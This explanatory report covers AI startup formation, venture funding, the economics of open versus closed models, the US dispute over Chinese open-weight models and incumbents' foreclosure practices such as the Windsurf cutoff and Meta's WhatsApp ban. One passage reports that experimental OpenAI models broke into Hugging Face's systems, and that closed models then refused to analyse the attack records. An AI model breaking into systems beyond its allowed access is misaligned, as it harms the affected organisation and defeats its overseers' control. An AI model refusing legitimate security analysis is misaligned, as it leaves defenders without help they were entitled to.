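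Deals under $100 million raised money at about the same yearly rate from 2024 to mid-2026. They came to about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first six months of 2026. Their share of the total fell from 43.8 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in the first half of 2026 because the total grew enormously, so the fall doesn't show that larger deals took money from smaller startups. An estimated 5,674 American companies raised their first venture round in those six months. That put 2026 on course for a record of more than 10,000, all competing for roughly the same amount of money as before.

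The record is also recent, and it may be mainly American. The number of US venture deals rose by less than 1 percent in 2025, according to the trade association's yearbook (NVCA, 2026). *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, an investor newsletter (Dominguez, 2026), reports fewer deals worldwide through September 2026 and US investment of $515.8 billion over the same nine months. Subtracting the half-year total implies about $103 billion for the third quarter, half the average of the previous two quarters. The giant rounds of early 2026 may therefore not be a good guide to a normal year.

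### What else changed in late 2022

ChatGPT arrived after interest rates had risen sharply and while economies were still recovering from the pandemic. Venture investors were pulling back, and technology companies were laying people off. Any of these changes could have affected industries that use a lot of AI differently from other industries.

The pandemic is the easiest alternative explanation to test. The later growth of exposed industries is unlikely to be a rebound from 2020, because the most exposed are software and other computing businesses, which probably weren't hit hardest that year. When Bena and colleagues let industries with many closures in 2020 and 2021 follow their own trends, the estimates barely changed. Leaving out 2020 made them slightly larger.

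Founders in exposed industries became more likely to come from fast-growing employers and no more likely to come from shrinking ones, which suggests that layoffs were not pushing people to start companies. Gupta and colleagues likewise saw no clear increase in the number of people who left an exposed startup to found a company.

Higher interest rates are harder to rule out as an explanation. When Gupta and colleagues studied staff cuts, they compared startups in the same industry and state, and got the same result after dropping every company that had already raised venture capital. They could not use such fine controls when they studied investors and new firms. Investors short of cash might make smaller first investments with or without AI, so the 12 percent fall in the size of those investments is weaker evidence than the fall in employment. Higher interest rates should, if anything, have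 discouraged new startups, so they don't readily explain why more appeared in exposed markets.

In China, the government dropped most of its "zero-Covid" restrictions in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, and the reopening could have helped business districts more than quiet suburbs of the same city. Several cities also began subsidising cloud computing and digital startups in 2023. To address the subsidies, Cai and colleagues compared each cell that had AI patents with the five nearest cells that had none, and still found about four extra firms a quarter. This comparison would not remove the effect of a subsidy aimed at a particular technology park.

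A revision of China's company law, passed in December 2023, also required owners to pay in their pledged capital within five years. This gave them a new reason to register a small firm instead of a large one, although the shift toward small firms had started about a year earlier.

### Do the new firms last, and are they new?

Most of these companies are too young to judge. Ewens and colleagues could follow cloud-era startups for at least five years, while a firm founded in 2024 has had two. The most encouraging result is from the Chicago dissertation, in which new firms in AI-compatible industries were more likely to survive, grew faster and attracted more educated workers. If that holds up, cheap AI has improved the average startup as well as increasing the number of startups. That would be surprising, because the simple model of cheap tests predicts more failures. The dissertation's explanation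 is that cheaper experiments help able founders most. The failures may also be yet to come, since a founder with no employees and a small AI bill can keep a struggling company alive for a long time.

Official forecasts of business formation need to be read with care for a similar reason. The Census Bureau uses data on earlier applicants to predict how many new applicants will become employers. If founders now use AI for work they would once have hired someone to do, fewer of them will become employers than the Bureau predicts. Many of the others could still be running real businesses, which a count of employers would miss. Counting applications instead would include people who applied but never started a business.

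Bena and colleagues tried to separate startups that sell products built on generative AI from those that only use it internally. An automated search of company websites and other public sources classified 42.8 percent of the startups it could categorize from 2023 or later as selling such products. Of all the AI-based companies they found, 57 percent make applications for a particular industry or type of work. This is good evidence that founders aren't just using AI to run ordinary businesses more cheaply. But the search could classify only about half of the companies, and it relied heavily on how they describe themselves.

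A product can also depend on AI without being new. A hundred near-identical invoice apps, for example, could all count as AI-based. The studies measure how many firms enter and what tools they use, but nobody has yet measured how much the firms' products differ from one another or from what customers could already buy. A few AI startups have become very valuable. SpaceX, for example, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA. If most of the eventual benefit comes from a few such companies, averages over three or four years could miss it.

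### Cheap access, but not open weights

ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot are closed products. Studies that compare the periods before and after their release test what happens when a capable AI becomes easy and cheap to use, but they can't show whether open weights would have led to more startups or fewer. They also don't isolate the effect of price. ChatGPT brought new abilities, a simple way to use them and wide publicity at the same time, so the results don't show what would happen if the cost of an existing model fell by half.

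The American startups in these studies relied mostly on other companies' models. Bena and colleagues found that only 1.3 percent of AI-based startups build core models, infrastructure or data layers. For 43.8 percent, another company's API was essential to the main product, and a further 51 percent combined outside AI services with substantial work of their own. When companies named the AI tools they used internally, OpenAI's products made up 49 percent of the mentions and Anthropic's 22 percent, with GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Google making up the rest. Founders evidently did not need open weights to start these companies, but a supplier could hurt many of them by raising its prices or withdrawing access.

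China is a partial exception. ChatGPT was never officially available on the mainland, though some people reached it through foreign accounts and proxy connections. Chinese companies soon released substitutes. Cai and colleagues note that most of these were open-source or had open weights, so some of the extra small firms may exist because of open models. The study can't separate them from firms that used a closed service such as Baidu's ERNIE Bot, or from firms whose founders had only read about ChatGPT and decided it was a good time to start a company. To measure the effect of openness, researchers would have to compare founders who had access to the same closed services, only some of whom could also download a good model.

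## Must the model be open, or is a cheap API enough?

Most founders can start a company with a cheap API, and most of those in the American studies evidently did. Open weights become more valuable later, when a company wants to change its model, keep customers' data on its own machines, or keep operating after a supplier withdraws. Open weights also limit what closed suppliers can charge, which helps even companies that never download a model.

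### What a startup gets from each

A startup can pay a hosting company to run an open model and use it through the company's API. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson counts dozens of such hosts, which generally charge less than a tenth of the price of frontier models per token. For the founders of the invoice app, a hosted open model takes no more work to use than a closed one. If the host raises its price, they can buy the same model from another host.

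Founders would rarely save money at the start by running the model themselves. An hour on one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 in late November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Renting one chip full-time therefore costs about $5,200 a month, however little the founders use it. At a hosted price of $3 per million tokens, $5,200 buys about 1.7 billion tokens. If each invoice takes 1,000 tokens, the app would have to produce 1.7 million invoices a month before renting the chip became cheaper, and more if the founders needed extra chips or had to pay someone to maintain them.

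A smaller model needs less hardware but is less capable. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on a general index. The best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top, and the best for a single graphics chip scores 23 below. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI, but its report includes many figures that don't support its case.

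Open weights give a company much more freedom to change the model, as Cursor did when it trained Kimi K2.5 further for programming. Some closed developers also let customers train a customised version, but it stays on the developer's computers and the developer decides how long to offer it. A company can also use a downloaded model for work that a closed supplier's safety filters block. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models. Leading closed models refused to analyse the records of the attack because the request looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. This account comes from the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, an American developer of open models.

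Licences can limit some of this freedom once a startup succeeds. Alderson gives the example of Kimi K2.6, whose licence requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently in their product.

Privacy depends on who runs the model. A startup that runs it on its own computers can keep customers' data in-house, but if it uses a hosting company, that company receives the data just as a closed developer would. A startup can use a Chinese model without sending data to China by having an American company host it. Closed suppliers have an advantage with cautious customers, because their services usually come with a security audit, terms for handling American health records, and an option to retain no data. A small company running its own model has to arrange all this itself.

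The best argument for a downloaded copy is continuity, since nobody can switch it off the way a company can switch off an API. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality.

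Developers often use both open and closed models. In May 2026, SlashData, a research firm, and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. They found that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed models, and half used both. But only 51 percent of those using open models ran them in production, meaning in a finished product or service, compared with 63 percent of those using closed models. That works out to about 40 percent of all the developers with an open model in production and about 45 percent with a closed one.

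The 12-point gap probably matters little to startups. At small businesses, 54 percent of developers using closed models had reached production, about the same as for open models, whose rate was between 53 and 57 percent at companies of every size. The gap appears at large enterprises, where the rate for closed models rises to 73 percent. Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of good tools for running open models. Asked about obstacles, 27 percent of developers named computing costs, 26 percent security, privacy or compliance, and 24 percent maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough.

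### How an exit option limits prices

Customers have an exit option if they can leave a supplier for a usable alternative, and this limits what the supplier can charge. Suppose an equally good open model costs $3 per million tokens, and switching to it costs the equivalent of another $2. Customers would then gain by leaving any closed supplier that charges more than $5, so a supplier that wants to keep its customers can charge at most about $5, even to those who would never switch.

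The $2 is a one-off cost spread over later use. If rewriting and testing the software costs $20,000, and the company expects to use 10 billion tokens before it next changes models, switching costs $2 per million tokens. For a company that expects to use only 1 billion tokens, the same work costs $20 per million, and the limit is $23. Switching is therefore a more realistic option for heavy users than for a startup with few customers.

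A supplier may make more money by raising its price and losing some customers. Suppose 100 customers each use a million tokens, and half can switch for $2 and half for $20. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the supplier takes in $500 if it charges everyone $5. If it charges $23 and the first half leave, it takes in $1,150 from the rest. Customers for whom switching is expensive therefore benefit from others' ability to leave only if enough others can do so and the supplier can't charge each group a different price.

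A quality gap also loosens the limit. Suppose the closed model gets 1 invoice in 100 wrong and the open model gets 2 in 100 wrong, and each mistake costs 50 cents to put right. A million tokens produce 1,000 invoices, so the open model causes ten extra mistakes, which cost $5. The supplier can now charge up to $10 instead of $5. In general,

highest price = price of the open model + cost of switching + value of the quality gap.

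If the open model can't do the job at all, it doesn't limit the price.

Alderson compares open models to generic drugs. Once a drug has a generic version, its original maker has to cut the price and earn its profits from newer drugs. Similarly, a closed developer can charge a premium for its latest model until an open model matches it. Alderson borrows the idea from the economic theory of contestable markets, in which the threat of new competitors keeps prices down, but admits that it doesn't fit perfectly. The theory assumes that newcomers can enter without spending money they can't recover, whereas training a frontier model is extremely expensive. The theory fits hosting better, since a company can rent chips and sell access to a model that someone else has trained.

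Competition among closed suppliers can limit prices too, but if there are only a few, they may all raise prices, and any of them can turn a customer away. With an open model, a customer can choose among many hosts or run its own copy.

### How far behind, and how much cheaper?

Open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in September 2026. Mozilla cites an average lag of four months from the research group Epoch AI, and Mozilla itself estimates 4.4 months using data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can handle. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 12 hours.

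Mozilla found that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can, or 12 hours when an open model can manage about seven. The length doubled every 3.9 months for open models, so they would catch up if both trends continued. However, Mozilla's calculation is a simplified version of METR's, and the small difference between the two growth rates is a weak basis for predicting that open models will catch up.

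The gap between open and closed models varies a lot by task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, led a ranking for building websites and almost matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks. On professional work graded by experts, Anthropic's Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead, which means winning about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent at finding several facts in a very long text, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41 percent. That difference could determine which model a startup that analyses contracts chooses. Many of these results come from the models' own developers.

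In September, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Five months earlier, the American makers of Mythos Preview had judged it too dangerous for general release. Open models therefore catch up quickly in at least one dangerous ability, as well as in the abilities that help startups.

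The best open models are cheaper than their closed rivals, but no longer by a factor of ten. Mozilla puts the leading open model three points behind the top closed model on the general index, at 60 percent of the price. Compared with Fable 5, it is two points behind at 30 percent of the price. Companies that can use older or smaller models can save much more. The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 has fallen by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that most corporate work, such as summarising documents and answering customers, doesn't need the smartest model.

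Prices can also rise. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek multiplied its price for output by between 2.3 and 4.6, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. If the $3 model in the earlier example rose to $9, the limit on the closed supplier's price would rise from $5 to $11. But because the model's weights are open, another host could sell it for less if its costs allowed.

### What OpenRouter's figures measure

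Many claims about the popularity of open models rely on data from OpenRouter, the marketplace where Tunguz found that open models handled 69.1 percent of traffic. DeepSeek took first place there by number of requests in August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens that month had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Chinese models processed 60 percent of the tokens used by American businesses on OpenRouter, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

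These figures cover only requests sent through OpenRouter. They leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run open models on their own machines, so they could overstate or understate open models' share of the wider market. They also count tokens or requests, not money. If a company spends $100 on a closed model at $10 per million tokens and $100 on an open model at $1 per million, it gets 10 million tokens from the first and 100 million from the second. The open model then accounts for 91 percent of the tokens but half of the spending.

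Other sources show much less use of open models. Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI, found that 6.1 percent of those buying AI in July 2026 paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 percent in January (Fortune, 2026). That figure excludes companies that download a model and run it themselves. The World Economic Forum article cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that three suppliers handle 88 percent of the API traffic behind American enterprises' AI products. These numbers can all be right, because a small group of companies can process an enormous number of cheap tokens.

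Customers also seem to be missing large savings. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) introduces research by Nagle and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology that used OpenRouter data. Closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. Yet open models reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release, soon narrowed the gap, and cost 87 percent less to run, MIT Sloan reports. Nagle and Yue looked for customers who used a closed model when a better open one was available for less. They estimated that moving this demand to open models would cut average spending by more than 70 percent and save about $25 billion a year worldwide.

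The $25 billion is probably more than customers could really save. It extends results from one marketplace to the whole world, and some of the higher price may pay for reliability or support that benchmarks don't measure. Switching also costs money. Nagle told TFiR that companies like having a supplier they can blame when something goes wrong. He also thought some avoid open models because they mistakenly believe these are worse for privacy.

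This weakens the exit option. If customers won't leave for a better model at a much lower price, a closed supplier has little reason to match that price. But open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic has since risen from about 20 percent to 69.1 percent, so at least some users have overcome these obstacles, though the rise could also come from new customers or from a few companies using far more tokens.

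### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some coding tests, and it was free to download. Within days, reports appeared that the Trump administration was again considering limits on Chinese models.

iFeng's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes four plans that officials had worked on the year before. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and drafted a rule under its powers over supply chains. Security agencies discussed publishing warnings. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' safety and accepted liability for any incident. Colleagues who feared the plans would hold back innovation stopped all four, but some of those colleagues had since left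 the government.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and training K3 on Nvidia chips it was not allowed to have. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

The newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on behalf of nearly 200 companies. The signatories included Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they thought would leave a few giants in control of the market without stopping the models from spreading. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, they also wanted better American open models. Suhail Doshi, a member who founded the startup Particle, predicted that "hundreds of companies"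 would "instantly die" and that the rest would have to pay Anthropic. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* presents the dispute as one between small companies and the industry's giants.

Many large technology companies, however, sided with the startups. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter in favour of open weights. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 25 organisations signed it at first, not including OpenAI or Anthropic. The longer list of signatories on Microsoft's website includes Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, although its chief executive also opposed a ban.

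The signatories argued that startups could build on open models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argued that competition would spread to chips, hosting and applications, and that customers could avoid depending on one supplier. They asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". Their letter supports open weights in general and never mentions China, so someone could accept all of it and still prefer models made outside China.

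Most signatories had something to gain. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that wider use of open models would bring Nvidia more chip customers. Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, would get cheaper models and more control over them. Forlini suspects that OpenAI's main worry was the government deciding which models a company may offer. Hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which make money by running other companies' models, also signed. Anthropic had the opposite interest, since limits on Chinese rivals would reduce pressure on its prices. The claims about competition therefore need evidence on costs and alternatives, which a long list of signatures doesn't provide.

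### Would hundreds of startups die?

Nobody knows how many American startups rely on Chinese models. The News repeats an estimate that about 80 percent of US AI startups use them. eWeek attributes a narrower estimate to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that 80 percent of developers who use open-source tools use Chinese models. If half of all startups used such tools, that would imply about 40 percent used Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* suggests that a majority of startups use them somewhere in their systems, but a startup can use a model without depending on it.

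The threat would be greatest for companies that spend a large part of their revenue on AI. Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, said it had cut the cost of running its models by 90 percent by moving from Anthropic to DeepSeek. Moving back at the same prices would multiply that cost by ten. At that ratio, a company that spends 2 percent of its revenue on a Chinese model would spend 20 percent, which would hurt, but it might survive. A company that spends 12 percent would have to spend 120 percent, so it would need to raise its prices, find another cheap model or close.

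Other cheap models exist. American closed developers sell smaller versions of their models, and Tunguz lists open models from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Allen Institute, a research organisation. Nvidia has promised to spend $26 billion over five years on open AI. In early October 2026 Reflection released Beam, a large open model for coding and for agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. By December, startups therefore had at least one more American option than when Doshi made the claim.

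The House committees still concluded in November that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. OpenRouter's figures support that conclusion. Eight of its ten most used models in August were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

Hosting a Chinese model in the United States keeps a startup's data from the model's developer, but the startup could still lose access if the government bans the model. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, considers a ban nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights. That is true for a programmer with a private copy, but few young companies run large models themselves, and American hosts are easy to find and regulate. An order aimed at hosts could therefore hurt startups badly even if people kept sharing the models.

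A sudden ban might well put some companies out of business, but "hundreds" is a founder's guess. The House committees wrote that replacing a model can take months of work, so the damage would depend heavily on how much notice companies got. Some of the damage would also go unseen, because some founders would never test their ideas if AI services became ten times as expensive.

### What Washington decided

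By December 2026 the US government had not banned commercial use of Chinese open models. In the summer a White House official had dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation". Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese open-model developers on the Entity List over distillation. A listing might not have cut startups off. Zhipu was already on the list in July, when Hugging Face could still use its GLM-5.2. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) says, however, that a listing would effectively block American access without a licence.

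In late July the Department of Homeland Security ordered US federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems and stop buying its products, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The order became public on 19 October. Agencies must also remove other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, so a startup that builds on it loses those customers even if it runs the model on American computers.

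Two proposals in Congress would go further. The China FIREWALL Act would stop the whole federal government from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would make the Pentagon avoid models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and any model substantially derived from theirs. Cursor's version of Kimi K2.5 would presumably count. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. The House committees' recommendations, published on 20 November, include building an American alternative and keeping better track of which models companies run.

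A Commerce Department rule may affect startups more, although it doesn't restrict what they use. Since 19 November, it has required licences that limit Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres outside China. People familiar with the companies told The Business Times that Zhipu's next major model, due in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects to wait a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses its overseas computing altogether. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation have also slowed Chinese developers. If open models fell ten months behind instead of four, closed suppliers could charge a premium for each new ability for six months longer.

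## How can incumbents hold startups back, and do they?

A startup with a good cheap model still needs computing power, customers and access to other companies' platforms. Whoever controls these can refuse to supply the startup, compete with it while supplying it, restrict what it may build, cut it off from customers, or buy it. AI companies have done all of these, usually giving a reason other than suppressing competition. The best evidence of *foreclosure*, which means using control over an input or a sales channel to shut rivals out of a market, comes from Meta's exclusion of other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp. Nobody has measured how many startups such practices have prevented.

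### Why a good model may not be enough

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) argues that a few firms will dominate generative AI even if knowledge of how to build the models spreads. It uses economist David Teece's 1986 framework, in which an innovator's profit depends on how easily others can copy the innovation and on who controls the complementary assets needed to sell it.

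Copying is fairly easy in AI. Patents do little to protect a model, and engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Secrets also leak, as when the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared online in March 2023, a week after the company began accepting requests for access. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models introduced by startups and academic groups were derived from Llama. But customers kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so those companies evidently had advantages that free weights did not remove.

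Azoulay and colleagues describe six complementary assets:

- computing power for training
- the capacity to run a model for many users
- safety procedures
- benchmarks
- training data that isn't public
- feedback from users, which may improve the model and attract more of them

Computing power is the simplest example. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, which would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices. Even if anyone could download a model trained on those chips, only a company with similar resources could train the next one. Strict rules requiring safety procedures could also hold startups back, since a large company can spread the cost over more customers.

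Such advantages can last for decades. The patents on the formulation of synthetic insulin expired more than 20 years ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market because of their brands and distribution. Azoulay told MIT Sloan it was a myth that open models would produce "an entrepreneurial free-for-all".

The paper is more optimistic about startups that build applications, such as the plumbers' invoice app. It predicts plenty of them, but they would depend on model developers' terms, much as smartphone app developers depend on Apple's and Google's. A large wave of startups is therefore possible even if a few companies dominate model development. That dominance mainly affects how much the startups can keep of what they earn and which products they may offer.

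The three economists' 2024 forecast has done reasonably well. Menlo Ventures estimates that three suppliers still handle most API traffic from American enterprises. But open models have stayed close behind, and OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies when the boom began, although they relied on larger ones for money and computing power. Azoulay and colleagues had allowed for the possibility that the most important assets would belong to firms that were new or did not exist yet.

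Each asset also matters more in some fields than in others. In structural biology, much of the training data is public and the users are experts. Soon after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, an academic group produced a competitor.

### Cutting off supply

Windsurf made a coding tool that ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut Windsurf's direct supply of the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf withdrew them from users on free and trial plans and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at three-quarters of the usual rate, according to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* (2025). It quickly found other companies to supply the older Claude models but had no direct access to the new Claude 4. The newsletter *Gemini 2.5 Pro June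 update now available in preview* adds that Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity.

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic said it was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships". Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said more directly that selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd", and mentioned a shortage of computing power.

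A shortage can't be the whole explanation. The coding tools Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin all seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 on the day it came out, according to The American Bazaar. All three competed with Claude Code, which Anthropic had launched that February, so Anthropic apparently objected more to OpenAI owning Windsurf than to competition from another coding tool. Later events fit this explanation. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Cognition, the maker of Devin, then bought most of what was left of Windsurf and announced that Windsurf users had full access to Claude again.

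A supplier that refuses a customer gives up revenue, so it gains only if enough of the customer's users move to its own product. Suppose a coding startup has 100 users, and the developer of its model earns $4 a month on each by selling the startup access. The developer would earn $10 a month on each user who moved to its own tool. Cutting off the startup would cost it $400 a month, so it would profit only if more than 40 users moved. That many might well move if the startup has no other supplier. But if the startup can switch models and keep 90 of its users, the developer would earn at most $100 a month from the other 10, less than the $400 it gave up.

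Being able to switch to another model therefore protects startups from suppliers that refuse to serve them, as well as from high prices. It protects them less when users want a particular model, which is presumably why Windsurf looked for other sources of Claude instead of relying on Gemini alone.

### Competing with customers

Many companies compete with their own customers. Supermarkets sell their own brands next to other companies' brands, and shoppers often pay less as a result. Competing with a supplier is dangerous for a startup because the supplier also sets one of the startup's largest costs.

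Suppose the invoice app charges each plumber $15 a month, of which $6 pays for the model and $5 covers everything else. The model's developer then launches its own invoice app at $10. Running the model costs the developer only $2, so with the same $5 of other costs it makes $3 a month on each plumber. The startup would lose $1 at that price, even if it is as efficient as the developer at everything it does itself.

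However, the developer was already making $4 a month on each plumber by supplying the startup. Taking those customers lowers its profit, so it needs some other reason. The lower price might attract many more plumbers, which would be ordinary competition. The developer might also fear that the startup will grow and then switch to another model, as Cursor did when it adapted Kimi K2.5. Setting a price to drive the startup out of business before it can switch would be foreclosure, which can look the same as ordinary competition to outsiders.

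A dispute in January 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an incumbent is holding competitors back. Anthropic sells flat-rate subscriptions that cover Claude Code. Users had found a way to use them with OpenCode, an open-source competitor, and Anthropic blocked the workaround. They could still reach Claude through the API, but it charges by the token, which is much more expensive for heavy users. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the workaround broke the company's terms and produced unusual traffic that made faults hard to diagnose. Anthropic may also be able to afford a flat rate only when its own software controls how much computing each task uses. We can't tell whether the API price was squeezing competitors without knowing what a heavy Claude Code user costs Anthropic, which isn't public.

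Azoulay and colleagues also ask whether a developer should be able to use the data startups use to adapt its model. If the invoice app's founders supply thousands of corrected invoices, the developer could learn what plumbers need from the company it is about to compete with. A contract can forbid this, but a small customer would struggle to check whether the developer complied.

### Terms that forbid building a rival

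OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms more broadly prohibit customers from using its services to build any competing product or service. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken these terms by using Claude Code. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry.

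The companies defend such terms mainly as protection against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them, and that the copies may lack the original's safeguards.

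The argument about cost is reasonable, because a company that expects rivals to copy its next model cheaply has less reason to pay for it. But the same terms may remove a startup's cheapest way to become independent. After a year, the invoice app's founders would have many dictated notes and finished invoices, ideal for training a small model of their own. A model that only writes invoices might not count as a competitor to Claude, but the founders would need a lawyer to be sure, and the answer could change if Anthropic began selling invoicing software. A ban on competing products covers more of a model developer's customers as the developer enters more markets.

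### Closing a sales channel

Businesses connect their own systems to WhatsApp through an API, and AI companies used it to offer chat assistants, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026, which would leave only its own, Meta AI. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, described these events in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

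Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for giving Meta AI a prominent place in WhatsApp. It added the new terms to the case in November and ordered Meta to suspend them a month later, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025). A WhatsApp spokesperson said that the interface "was never designed to be used for AI chatbots" and that the chatbots would put severe strain on WhatsApp's systems (The Star, *Italy antitrust watchdog may curb Meta as WhatsApp AI probe widens*, 2025).

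The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December and sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU escalates antitrust clash with Meta over WhatsApp AI assistant block*. On 4 March Meta let its competitors back in for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to the ban. Ribera said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no more details, according to Chan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. A fee could have this effect because many people use these services for free. At a hypothetical 5 cents per message, someone who received 20 replies a day would cost an assistant's maker $30 a month.

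On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives three reasons: WhatsApp appeared to be dominant in consumer messaging, Meta appeared to be abusing that position, and the market for assistants might suffer permanent damage before the investigation ended. The order lasts until the final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current rules, in 2019. Armellini's *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* (2026) reports that Italy dropped its own case the day before the order because the Commission's investigation now covered Italy too.

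Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Meta had earlier argued that free access would help giants at the expense of small firms. In April, a spokesperson told reporters that a French bakery that pays to take croissant orders on WhatsApp would be "picking up the tab for OpenAI" (PYMNTS). The Commission's decision, as summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, rejects Meta's arguments that competitors did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified excluding them, and that the fee gave them meaningful access.

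Britain's competition regulator opened a similar case on 9 December 2026 and said it was prepared to impose temporary measures. Meta had launched its own agent, Muse, for British WhatsApp users while barring several competing agents, according to The News International's *Meta faces UK probe over access for rival AI agents on WhatsApp* (2026). Meta said people can find AI assistants in app stores, on websites and on their devices. Neither regulator has yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

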